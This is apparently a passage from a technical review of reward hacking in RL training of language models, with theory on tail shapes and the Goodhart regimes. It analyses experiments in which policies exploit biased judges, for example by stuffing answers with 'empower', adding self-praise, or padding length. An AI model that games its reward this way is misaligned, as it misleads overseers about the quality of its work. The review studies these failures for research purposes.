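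One such policy comes from scaling up the probabilities of all answers with a proxy reward above a threshold t until they total c/t, for some constant c. These answers each score more than t, so the average proxy reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most (c/t) × log(1/P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. The figures below are for c = 10 and P(U > x) = 1/x³.

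| Threshold t | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in average proxy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time and gets its reward from the other 0.001%. With an exponential tail, the same construction requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at every threshold. With a normal tail, it requires about 500 nats at t = 100 and far more at higher thresholds.

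If the gold reward is light-tailed, these policies don't raise it, because a light-tailed quantity can't move far on a small KL budget. This argument doesn't require V and X to be independent or the policy to have any special structure. A language model builds its answer token by token and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any reweighting of whole answers, there is a policy that produces it.

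The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence has no maximum for any β, so the objective doesn't determine where training goes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that both terms may grow together and that V may grow with them. They think V is likely to stay near its starting value if developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target, but they support this with a toy model rather than a proof.

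When the error is light-tailed and independent, they reach the opposite result. If V is light-tailed and unbounded, the expected gold reward goes to infinity as the penalty weakens. This happens because m(v) cancels, as described earlier, so the distribution of quality is the same as it would be without the error.

They omit independence from the formal statement of this theorem but say in their discussion that it is required, as it is for both threshold results. Without independence, the earlier length bonus with α = 3 and ρ = −0.5 would be a counterexample, since all its variables are normally distributed and V keeps falling forever. The theorem also requires tails thinner than any exponential. If the error has an exponential tail, m(v) becomes infinite once 1/β reaches the tail's rate of decay, and no optimal policy exists for smaller β.

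For the paper's one training run, Kwa and colleagues used a reward model based on Pythia 1B, a small open language model, as the gold reward. To make the proxy, they added a heavy-tailed bonus to its score based on how many times an answer contained the word "the". They trained Pythia 1B on this proxy with PPO and a penalty that adjusted itself to keep the KL near a target. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later its answers were mostly "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, so the count itself can't have had a long tail. The extreme rewards must have come from the function that turned counts into points. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

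A different penalty can close the loophole. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large probability ratios. At order two it equals log(1 + χ²), with the same χ² that Laidlaw and colleagues use. In the three rows of the table it is 9.2, 13.8 and 18.4, so it rises as the KL divergence goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for tails that decay like exp(−x^θ), even when θ is below one. They had to create the heavy tails artificially in their controlled tests.

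### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method built for attacking chatbots. The best sequence scored a little over 2 points, but Llama had almost no chance of generating it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and an average reward gain below 0.03, whereas the theorem describes enormous gains at little KL divergence.

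Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, which can't cause overoptimization if they are independent of quality. This makes the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors in those experiments probably depended on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Measurements from 2026 mostly give the same result. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fitted a normal curve to the top 20% of scores on competition mathematics questions from one model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of newer reward models. The curve fit well in all the examples examined, even though the rest of each distribution was lopsided or had several peaks. But the outcome of strong optimization depends on one-in-a-million answers, which are much further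 into the tail than the top 20%.

Estimates of the tail index can easily mislead. The index is zero for exponential-like tails and positive for power laws. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured it for toxicity scores between 0 and 1 and got 0.9 to 1.2, which suggests an extremely heavy tail. After a transformation that undid the squeezing of scores into that range, the index was close to zero or slightly negative. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Zhou also notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds.

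The scale of the scores also matters. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt from how closely answers cluster near the perfect score. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so they can't be heavy-tailed in the usual sense. Any reward can be mapped into this range without changing how it ranks answers. The mapping rules out policies that defeat a KL penalty by earning arbitrarily high reward with little KL divergence, but it doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, because best-of-n uses only the ranking.

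### Light tails without independence

Light tails are not enough, even when the error favors no quality level on average. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality, V, is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed everywhere.

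Very high proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers. A score of 10 requires either an answer ten standard deviations above average or a mediocre answer with an error about five times the error's own standard deviation, and the second is far more common. The error is harmful because the best answers don't get a similarly large one, which they would need to compete.

The limit of the average V is 1, not zero as the paper states. Within the noisy band, an answer with V = 1 needs a smaller error to reach the threshold than one with V = 0, and this difference dominates at high thresholds. The average V falls from about 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to 0.32 at 4, then rises to 0.77 at 20. If the error had the same variance for all answers, the average V would be about 4 at a threshold of 20 and would keep rising. In this example, the error's dependence on V therefore caps the gain but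 doesn't eliminate it.

Moving the noisy band does produce the failure they had in mind. If only answers with V between −1 and 0 have errors, the limit is 0 and strong selection gains nothing. If the band runs from −3 to −2, the limit is −2, so strong selection leaves V well below its starting point, even though the proxy is unbiased and light-tailed.

Real reward models show a similar pattern. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems had checkable solutions, so V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Incorrect answers scored lower on average, but their scores often had a larger variance.

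If both groups have normal scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and incorrect answers, the larger standard deviation eventually wins. When incorrect answers have the lower mean and the larger spread, accuracy first rises with n and then falls toward zero. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly n*, where

$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

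With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the larger standard deviation is only 1.1, n* is about 5 × 10²¹, far more samples than anyone could draw. A prediction that accuracy goes to zero is therefore of little practical use until someone has measured the difference between the standard deviations. Yano and colleagues estimate this difference from the scores alone and stop sampling near n*, which raised accuracy on the problems where it would otherwise have declined.

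### Weak, strong and benign forms

Two papers classify and name these outcomes, but their definitions differ slightly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation between proxy and goal among only the top-scoring items. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero and strong if it turns negative.

An exponential error with a goal between 0 and 1 gives the weak form, so the goal stays level past some threshold, as in the exponential column above. With normal distributions, the correlation also goes to zero, but very slowly. The earlier power-law errors, whose tails are thicker than the goal's, give the strong form. If the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation goes to one and the proxy improves as selection gets stronger.

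For a goal between 0 and 1, their rule of thumb for power-law errors would require a correlation of about 0.99995 between proxy and goal to choose the top 1% safely. The rule isn't universal, since in their example with a power-law goal, problems began only near the top one in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also describe an "infinite" form, in which the goal falls without limit as selection gets stronger. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker for worse items. Strong selection therefore picks the worst items, because their errors have the thickest tail.

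In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence and base their definitions mainly on the goal. In the benign form, the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak form, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. In the strong form, it goes to its minimum. The power-law column above is strong by the 2024 definition, because V declines as the proxy rises, but only weak by the 2025 definition, because V falls back only to its average. The table below lists their cases in the terms used here.

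| Gold reward | Error | If independent | If dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed | Depends on which tail is heavier | No result |
| Heavy-tailed | Light-tailed | No Goodhart effect | No result |
| Light-tailed | Heavy-tailed | Weak, worse with thicker tails | Strong, worse with lighter tails |
| Light-tailed | Light-tailed | Benign | Benign |

Each of the two entries for dependent errors comes from a single worked example. In the heavy-tailed example, large errors go mostly to answers with a gold reward near zero, its minimum. Among answers with a proxy reward above m, the average gold reward shrinks like 1/m^(b−1), where b is larger for lighter tails. The surprising result that lighter tails make the outcome worse comes from how this example couples error to gold reward.

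The benign entry covers only jointly normal variables in which the gold reward has the larger variance. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe it too broadly, as showing that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. The noisy-band example has light tails, but it caps the gold reward at 1, which makes it weak by their definition. The length bonus with α = 3 and ρ = −0.5 is jointly normal, but the bonus has nine times the variance of the gold reward, so their result doesn't apply.

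### Length as an error

A bonus of α per word has the same kind of tail as the distribution of answer lengths. Suppose a model ends its answer after each word with probability 1/300, so answers average 300 words. The chance of exceeding ℓ words is then about e^(−ℓ/300), an exponential tail, which is on the border between safe and unsafe. A bonus that grows with the square of the length would be heavy-tailed.

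With the earlier weight of 0.2 per hundred words, m(v) is finite only when β is above 0.6. At a smaller β, there is no optimal policy, because longer answers always raise the reward by more than they raise the KL penalty. Limiting answers to 4,000 words cuts off the tail and restores an optimal policy, but many of its answers may reach the limit. If length is independent of quality, then at β = 0.3 half the answers reach the limit and the average is about 3,850 words, while the distribution of quality is the same as without the bonus.

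If length depends on quality, the length bonus can make bad answers more common than good ones. Suppose good answers (V = 1) and bad ones (V = 0) start out equally common, but good ones average 300 words and bad ones 600. At β = 1, with the limit in place, the gold reward multiplies the weight of good answers by 2.7 relative to bad ones. The length bonus multiplies the weight of bad answers by 17.8 and that of good ones by 2.5. The optimized policy therefore gives bad answers 72% of the time, compared with 27% if the gold reward alone were optimized.

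## A judge with a bonus for a chosen feature

A developer rarely knows how a bias depends on quality, and training rarely reaches the optimum that the formulas describe. Wang and colleagues ran the most complete training experiment with a composite proxy, in an environment called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). They trained a small language model eight times, planting one bonus in each run. Six runs ended in reward hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478.

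### Eight training runs

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, served as both the clean judge and the biased judge. The clean judge graded each answer against a written rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and this score was the gold reward. The biased judge checked the answer for one chosen feature, which earned a bonus of α = 0.5.

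The prompts came from VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with checkable constraints, and HealthBench, a set of synthetic medical conversations with grading rubrics. On each dataset, Wang and colleagues tried bonuses for four features. The lexical bonus rewarded particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench. The format bonus rewarded a rigid structure, which on VerInstruct meant dividing the answer into three parts. The tone bonus rewarded blessing phrases, and the self-praise bonus rewarded remarks about how well the answer met the request.

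At α = 0.5, an answer that has the feature and a gold reward of 0.5 gets the same proxy reward as a perfect answer that lacks it. Adding the feature therefore raises the proxy reward whenever it lowers the gold reward by less than 0.5, which is also the most gold reward the optimal policy can lose under the earlier bound.

### When a run counts as hacked

To date the start of hacking, Wang and colleagues combined two signals. One is the average gap between proxy and gold reward. Since the bonus is all or nothing, this gap is

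$$G(t) = \alpha \times (\text{share of answers that earn the bonus at step } t),$$

so at α = 0.5 a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers earn it. The other signal is how common the feature is among answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, according to text-matching rules that do not involve the biased judge.

They smoothed both signals over five steps and looked for the earliest step where both passed their thresholds. They did this for every combination of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four prevalence thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). The onset is the most common of the 12 results, and the range runs from the earliest to the latest.

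Neither signal requires the gold reward to fall. Wang and colleagues define hacking as a rising bias while true quality stalls or declines, but this procedure would also find an onset for a harmless feature that became popular. The onset is best read as the step by which the policy has clearly taken up the feature. Even by that reading it comes slightly early, because an answer with the feature needs a gold reward of only 0.49 to enter the high-scoring group, while an answer without it needs 0.99.

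| Dataset | Feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

In the remaining two runs (tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench), the proxy and gold rewards stayed close together to the end. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in their domains for the policy to find in the time available. In the hacked runs, the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward leveled off or fell. The feature's prevalence rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset in all of these runs except format on VerInstruct, where the feature spread slowly and the range is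 by far the widest. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs without access to the gold reward, and it flagged all six hacked runs.

### Does the odds ratio explain the timing?

The last column of the table is their explanation for the different onsets. For each run, they took the answers from the first 60 steps, counted a gold reward above 0.5 as success, and calculated

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{\text{odds of the feature among successful answers}}{\text{odds of the feature among unsuccessful answers}}.$$

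A value of 1 means no association, and 0.53 means that if 10% of unsuccessful answers contain self-praise, 5.6% of successful ones do. Wang and colleagues argue that when a feature often accompanies success, training reinforces it along with whatever made the answer good, so hacking starts sooner. Training doesn't reinforce a feature in this way when it tends to accompany failure.

The ordering supports their claim, since within each dataset a lower odds ratio always goes with a later onset. If the two were unrelated, both sets of three would fall in this order by chance one time in 36. Across all six runs, the rank correlation is −0.83, and a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

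But these are hardly six independent tests. Self-praise is last on both datasets, and the bonuses for the two early features on HealthBench both reward a friendly closing line. Each result comes from a single run. The odds ratios for the three earliest runs are also close to 1, so at most the data suggest that features of bad answers are learned late. They don't show that features of good answers are learned early, because none of the six had a strong positive association with success.

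Wang and colleagues repeated two settings with smaller and larger bonuses and reported that the inverse relation held for every α, but their own figures are mostly inconsistent with that claim.

| Run | α | Onset | OR, first 60 steps | OR, first 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench lexical | 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| HealthBench lexical | 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HealthBench lexical | 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
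| VerInstruct format | 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| VerInstruct format | 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| VerInstruct format | 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 1.07 |

The lexical feature came first at every α, so it should have the higher odds ratio, but it has the lower one in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the 60-step figure at α = 0.5 reported in the main results. Within each setting, the 30-step odds ratios rise as the onset gets earlier. But α rises too, and a larger bonus is a more obvious reason for an earlier onset than a change in odds ratio from 0.77 to 0.81.

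The odds ratios also seem too close to 1 to explain delays this long. On average, the proxy reward for answers with the feature exceeds the reward for answers without it by α plus the difference in their average gold rewards. Suppose the policy learns a feature at a speed proportional to this margin, and that tone does not change the gold reward. For self-praise to take seven times as long as tone, its margin would have to be about 0.07 instead of 0.5, so self-praising answers would need an average gold reward about 0.43 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. That is hard to reconcile with an odds ratio of 0.53, which allows a difference in success rate of at most 16 percentage points, whatever the overall success rate.

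Starting frequency is a simpler candidate. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested it on flaws that judges already had. Some judges accept worthless answers to mathematics problems, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on data with chosen amounts of each pattern, to control how often it produced them. They defined a pattern's exposure as how often the policy produced it before training, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it exploited the one with the highest exposure first. The number of steps before exploitation was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure.

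If CHERRL's biased judge detects its feature reliably, exposure equals the feature's starting frequency. A feature seven times rarer would then take about seven times as long, which matches the ratio between steps 68 and 478. Rarity would also explain the two runs without hacking, as Wang and colleagues already suggest. They give no odds ratios for those two runs and no starting frequencies for the other six, so the two explanations can't be compared on their data.

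Lyu and colleagues' result may not carry over. Their policy was smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters, and before fine-tuning only 19 of its 174,760 answers contained one of the patterns. A closing "feel free" is ordinary writing and leaves the rest of the answer intact. Still, their method would settle the question. An experimenter could fine-tune Qwen3-4B until it used two features with different odds ratios equally often, then see whether the onsets still differed.

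### Changing the size of the bonus

Wang and colleagues found that raising the bonus, α, from 0.3 to 1.0 hardly changed how fast a feature spread after onset. On VerInstruct, the three-part format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence at α = 0.3 and α = 0.5, and 143 steps at α = 1.0. On HealthBench, the lexical feature went from 20% to 60% in 29, 18 and 20 steps at the same three values of α.

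They conclude that the speed depends on how hard the feature is for the model to produce. To check this, they explicitly asked Qwen3-4B to include each feature, 300 times per feature, and had the biased judges mark the results. The model succeeded every time with the lexical feature, 98.67% of the time with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% of the time with format.

Difficulty could plausibly explain why format spread more slowly than the other features, although the evidence is one difficult feature and one slow run. The slow climb from 20% to 30% also happened well below the 66% that the model could reach on request. Difficulty is a much weaker explanation of why α made so little difference. Qwen3-4B could produce the lexical feature every time, but doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 did not make it spread faster.

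The onsets get earlier as α grows, but part of this comes from how onset is defined. The thresholds for the gap are fixed numbers, and Wang and colleagues mention no adjustment for α. A gap between 0.08 and 0.12 requires 27% to 40% of answers to earn the bonus at α = 0.3, but only 8% to 12% at α = 1.0. In the format runs, for example, the feature reached 20% prevalence at steps 171, 171 and 169, but the onset moved from step 316 to step 262. The lexical feature did reach 20% prevalence earlier, at step 80 instead of step 139, so there the larger bonus probably did speed up discovery.

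The near-identical format runs could also mean that the three-part structure was spreading for reasons unrelated to the bonus. Training on the gold reward alone may favor tidy structure. Wang and colleagues trained such a model for comparison but don't report how many three-part answers it gave. If these were as common as in the other runs, neither the bonus nor the difficulty of the format would explain the growth.

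### How GRPO rescales a bonus

The arithmetic of GRPO offers a different explanation. The standard version takes each reward's distance from the group average and divides it by the group's standard deviation. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which describes a widely used training library, the resulting "advantage" of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, in proportion to its size. Suppose the policy draws eight answers to a prompt, all eight have the same gold reward, and one earns the bonus. The bonus raises the group average by α/8, so the answer that earned it stands 7α/8 above the average and the others α/8 below. The standard deviation is α/√8. The advantages are therefore

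$$\frac{7\alpha/8}{\alpha/\sqrt{8}} = \frac{7}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 2.47 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-\alpha/8}{\alpha/\sqrt{8}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{8}} \approx -0.35.$$

The weight α has canceled. In such a group, a bonus of 0.01 pushes the policy exactly as hard as a bonus of 1.

*Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) also notes that the advantages are the same whatever two values the reward takes. Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of a rewarded answer in a group of eight as √(7(1−q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that earns the reward. It equals 2.47 when one answer earns the reward, 0.94 when four do and 0.35 when seven do, so each answer with the feature is reinforced most strongly when the feature is rare. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that for one success in eight, worth one point, dividing by the group's standard deviation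 enlarges the advantage almost threefold. For a bonus of 0.3, it enlarges the advantage more than ninefold.

Exact ties are the extreme case. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films and books to people who had asked for suggestions online. They point out that dividing by the standard deviation can give a title that one of 40 people suggested the same advantage as a title that all 40 suggested. They describe this distortion as a worst case, and found that training on such fractional rewards could work well.

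If gold rewards differ within the group, α matters again. Let s be the standard deviation of the gold rewards in a group of eight, and suppose only one answer gets the bonus and its gold reward equals the group mean. Its advantage is then (7α/8)/√(s² + α²/8).

| Spread of gold rewards (s) | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | Increase from α = 0.3 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.47 | none |
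| 0.1 | 1.80 | 2.15 | 2.38 | 1.3 times |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 1.26 | 1.89 | 2.3 times |
| Any, without the division | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 3.3 times |

Normalization would therefore explain the flat results if gold rewards within a group usually lay within about 0.1 of each other. It would also fit the lexical runs, which sped up between α = 0.3 and 0.5 but not after that. However, three runs are too few to confirm a curve. Normalization also can't explain why format spread more slowly than the other features. That may still be due to the difficulty of producing it.

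Whether CHERRL's training code divides by the standard deviation is unknown, because Wang and colleagues name neither their training library nor their group size. It is the usual choice. The source code of verl, another common library, divides by the group's standard deviation plus one millionth unless the user turns this off, and it uses the version of the standard deviation that gives 2.47. (Dividing by n instead of n − 1 inside the standard deviation would give 2.65, again for any α.)

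Nobody has tested this explanation, but the test is simple. Hugging Face's library also has a setting that turns off the division, so that the size of each update depends on the raw rewards. If normalization was the cause, repeating the lexical runs at α = 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 with that setting should make the feature's growth depend strongly on α; otherwise the results should change little. Adam, the optimizer most developers use, cancels much of any overall change in update size, so the comparison needs some care.

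*GDPO* (2026) proposes a variant of GRPO that would make the size of α matter again. It criticizes GRPO because answers with quite different combinations of rewards can get the same advantage. For example, a group with total rewards of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as one with 0 and 2. The variant normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding them. verl's implementation applies the weights after that normalization, so when gold rewards tie, a bonus with α = 0.3 produces advantages 30% as large as those from a bonus with α = 1.0, before a final rescaling across the whole batch.

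### Smaller gains and real losses

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained models on separate benchmarks. They tested the VerInstruct models on IFBench, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, and the HealthBench models on HealthBench's own medical evaluation.

| Training reward | IFBench (trained on VerInstruct) | HealthBench (trained on HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-4B) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
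| Gold reward only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Gold reward + lexical bonus | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Gold reward + format bonus | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Gold reward + tone bonus | no hacking | 43.2 |
| Gold reward + self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |

On HealthBench, the models trained with lexical and tone bonuses scored higher than the original model but lower than the one trained on the gold reward alone. A regressional effect is enough to explain this, even if the features didn't make any answer worse.

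Because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, a bonus unrelated to quality weakens the effect of quality differences on the policy. Suppose gold rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, and half the answers have the chosen feature and get an unrelated bonus of 0.5. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so a given difference in quality moves the policy only 35% as much as it would without the bonus. Once all eight answers have the feature, the bonus cancels and differences in quality regain their full weight. If the loss on HealthBench is purely regressional, longer training should therefore recover much of it.

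The other four models scored below the original Qwen3-4B. A bonus independent of quality can't cause that under best-of-n or at the KL-regularized optimum, so the feature itself probably lowers quality here. For self-praise, the odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 suggested this from the beginning. For example, a closing paragraph about how well the answer meets every requirement may break an instruction about how the answer should end. Even if this trade-off stays the same throughout training, the damage to average quality is small while the feature is rare and grows as more answers adopt it.

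The lexical run on VerInstruct is the best candidate for an extremal effect. Early in training, the feature was slightly more common in successful answers, with an odds ratio of 1.09, yet the finished model scored 4.4 points below the original. The auditing tools that Wang and colleagues tested described the later answers using terms such as "empower" stuffing and repetition. The bonus is added only once, however often the word appears, but repeating the word may make the biased judge more likely to detect it. An answer stuffed with "empower" is probably bad, even though occasional use of the word is little indication of quality.

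This classification depends on small differences. IFBench has about 300 prompts, so each score has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points. The 8-point fall with self-praise is about twice the standard error of the difference, but the 4.4-point falls with lexical and format bonuses could easily be noise. The HealthBench score also fell with self-praise, from 42.8 to 36.1, which independently supports the claim that this feature does real harm.

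Results on more general benchmarks were mixed. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the evaluator may have the same preferences that the bonus encouraged. On WritingBench, the model trained with the bonus scored lower, at 3.9 compared with 4.4 without it.

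### How clean is the clean judge?

The same doubt applies to the gold reward, which comes from the same model as the bonus. Suppose the clean judge gives an undeserved 0.1 to answers that praise themselves. Once 80% of answers do so, the gold reward overstates average quality by 0.08, and the recorded decline is too small by the same amount. The gap between proxy and gold reward would not reveal this error, because it contains only the planted bonus.

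*Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias in a judge shifts its whole score curve by a constant, and so can neither create nor hide a divergence that develops during training. This is true if the judge is equally lenient with every answer. But if the judge favors a feature that becomes more common in the policy's answers, the bias adds more to the score as training goes on and changes the shape of the curve. *Rubric Dropout* partly guards against this by taking its gold score from a stronger judge in a different model family, which is less likely to share the training judge's biases, whereas CHERRL has no second judge of this kind.

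Wang and colleagues checked the clean judge against people. They sampled 24 training steps from different runs, and two of the authors graded the answers with the same rubrics. The average absolute difference between their scores and the judge's was 0.095, which is good agreement for a single answer but about the size of the gaps that define onset. It also doesn't show which way the judge errs. The average could be the same if the judge were too harsh early in training and too generous to self-praise later. Reporting the signed difference separately for answers with and without the feature would be a more useful check.

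The graders also used the rubrics, so they could not catch faults in them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that such faults can matter even with strong judges. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original, on 78.4% of prompts according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Training had made the model better at including the rubric's items, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The review also reports that under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited rubric items that did not deserve credit rose from 39% to 65% during training, so a judge's accuracy on early answers may not last.

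In CHERRL, the fall in gold reward measures damage as judged by Qwen3.5-27B with a rubric. Human readers could instead measure how much the bonus lowered the quality of answers, without the clean judge or a rubric, by comparing answers from the final models of a hacked run and the run without a bonus.

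## Length as the whole reward

As α increases, the gold reward V has less influence on which answers score highest under V + αB. In the limit, the feature B is the whole reward, and experimenters use the gold reward model only to evaluate the answers. With length as the feature, this looked surprisingly harmless in the first results, but in longer training the gold reward rose and then fell.

### A length reward that matched learned reward models

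Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, wanted to know how much of the apparent benefit of RLHF came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions that need long answers), Stack (technical questions from Stack Exchange) and RLCD (conversations with synthetic preference labels). On each dataset they trained one model against a learned reward model and another with the reward

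$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where len(y) is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target: 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is 1 at the target and falls equally fast on either side. Language models acting as simulated annotators then compared each model's answers with those of the starting model on 500 prompts. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

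| Model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO, learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 starting-model answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward came within two points of the learned reward model on every dataset. Any preference the annotators have for long answers can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers won only about half the time, even though it was longer than the length-trained model's answer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty matters because it discourages repetitive filler, which is improbable under the starting model, and so favors longer answers with more description. Removing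 the penalty made answers on these two datasets longer and less successful, as this explanation predicts.

### Five thousand steps

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, used the number of words divided by 100 as a simpler reward with no target. They trained a LLaMA-2-7B model on it with PPO for up to 5,000 steps, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Their gold reward was StarlingRM-34B, an open reward model. Every 500 steps, it scored the policy's answers to 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark.

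The gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps. It then fell for the rest of training while the length reward kept climbing. A second run, on the AlpacaFarm dataset, showed the same pattern.

A turn like this is a sign of an extremal effect. By the earlier covariance formula, a length reward raises the gold reward only while the current policy's longer answers tend to be better. PPO follows the formula only roughly. Kim and Seo's length-trained model averaged 351 tokens per answer, up from 126. Its rate of repeated four-word sequences rose from 0.05 to 0.32, and the share of sentences that GPT-4 judged relevant to the question fell from 85.9% to 76.5%. Longer answers ordinarily often contain more information, but these figures suggest that the optimized policy added length partly through repetition and less relevant sentences.

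### Training time or the shape of the reward?

Kim and Seo point out that Singhal and colleagues trained for at most 400 steps (most runs took 150 to 200), whereas their own first checkpoint after the start came at step 500. They only presume that both groups' runs followed the same curve, and that Singhal and colleagues stopped while it was still rising. This is plausible, but the two experiments differ in other ways that could matter just as much.

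Singhal and colleagues' formula gives a score of zero to an answer at twice the target length, so the reward did not favor ever-longer answers, however long the policy trained. Win rates from language-model judges might also have failed to show the decline, even in a long run. Kim and Seo's length-trained model still beat its starting model on Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 questions judged by GPT-4, with a win rate of 67.5%.

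Some evidence suggests that the shape of a length reward can determine whether it works. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without checking its answers. The model earned a point for correct formatting, plus a reward that rose with length to a peak and then fell. With the peak at half the maximum length, average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for a model trained on correctness. Rewarding formatting alone raised accuracy to 51.6%, so the length reward accounts for only a small part of the gain. Peaks at 40%, 60% and 80% of the maximum worked about as well. With the peak at the maximum, responses soon approached the length limit and began to exceed it.

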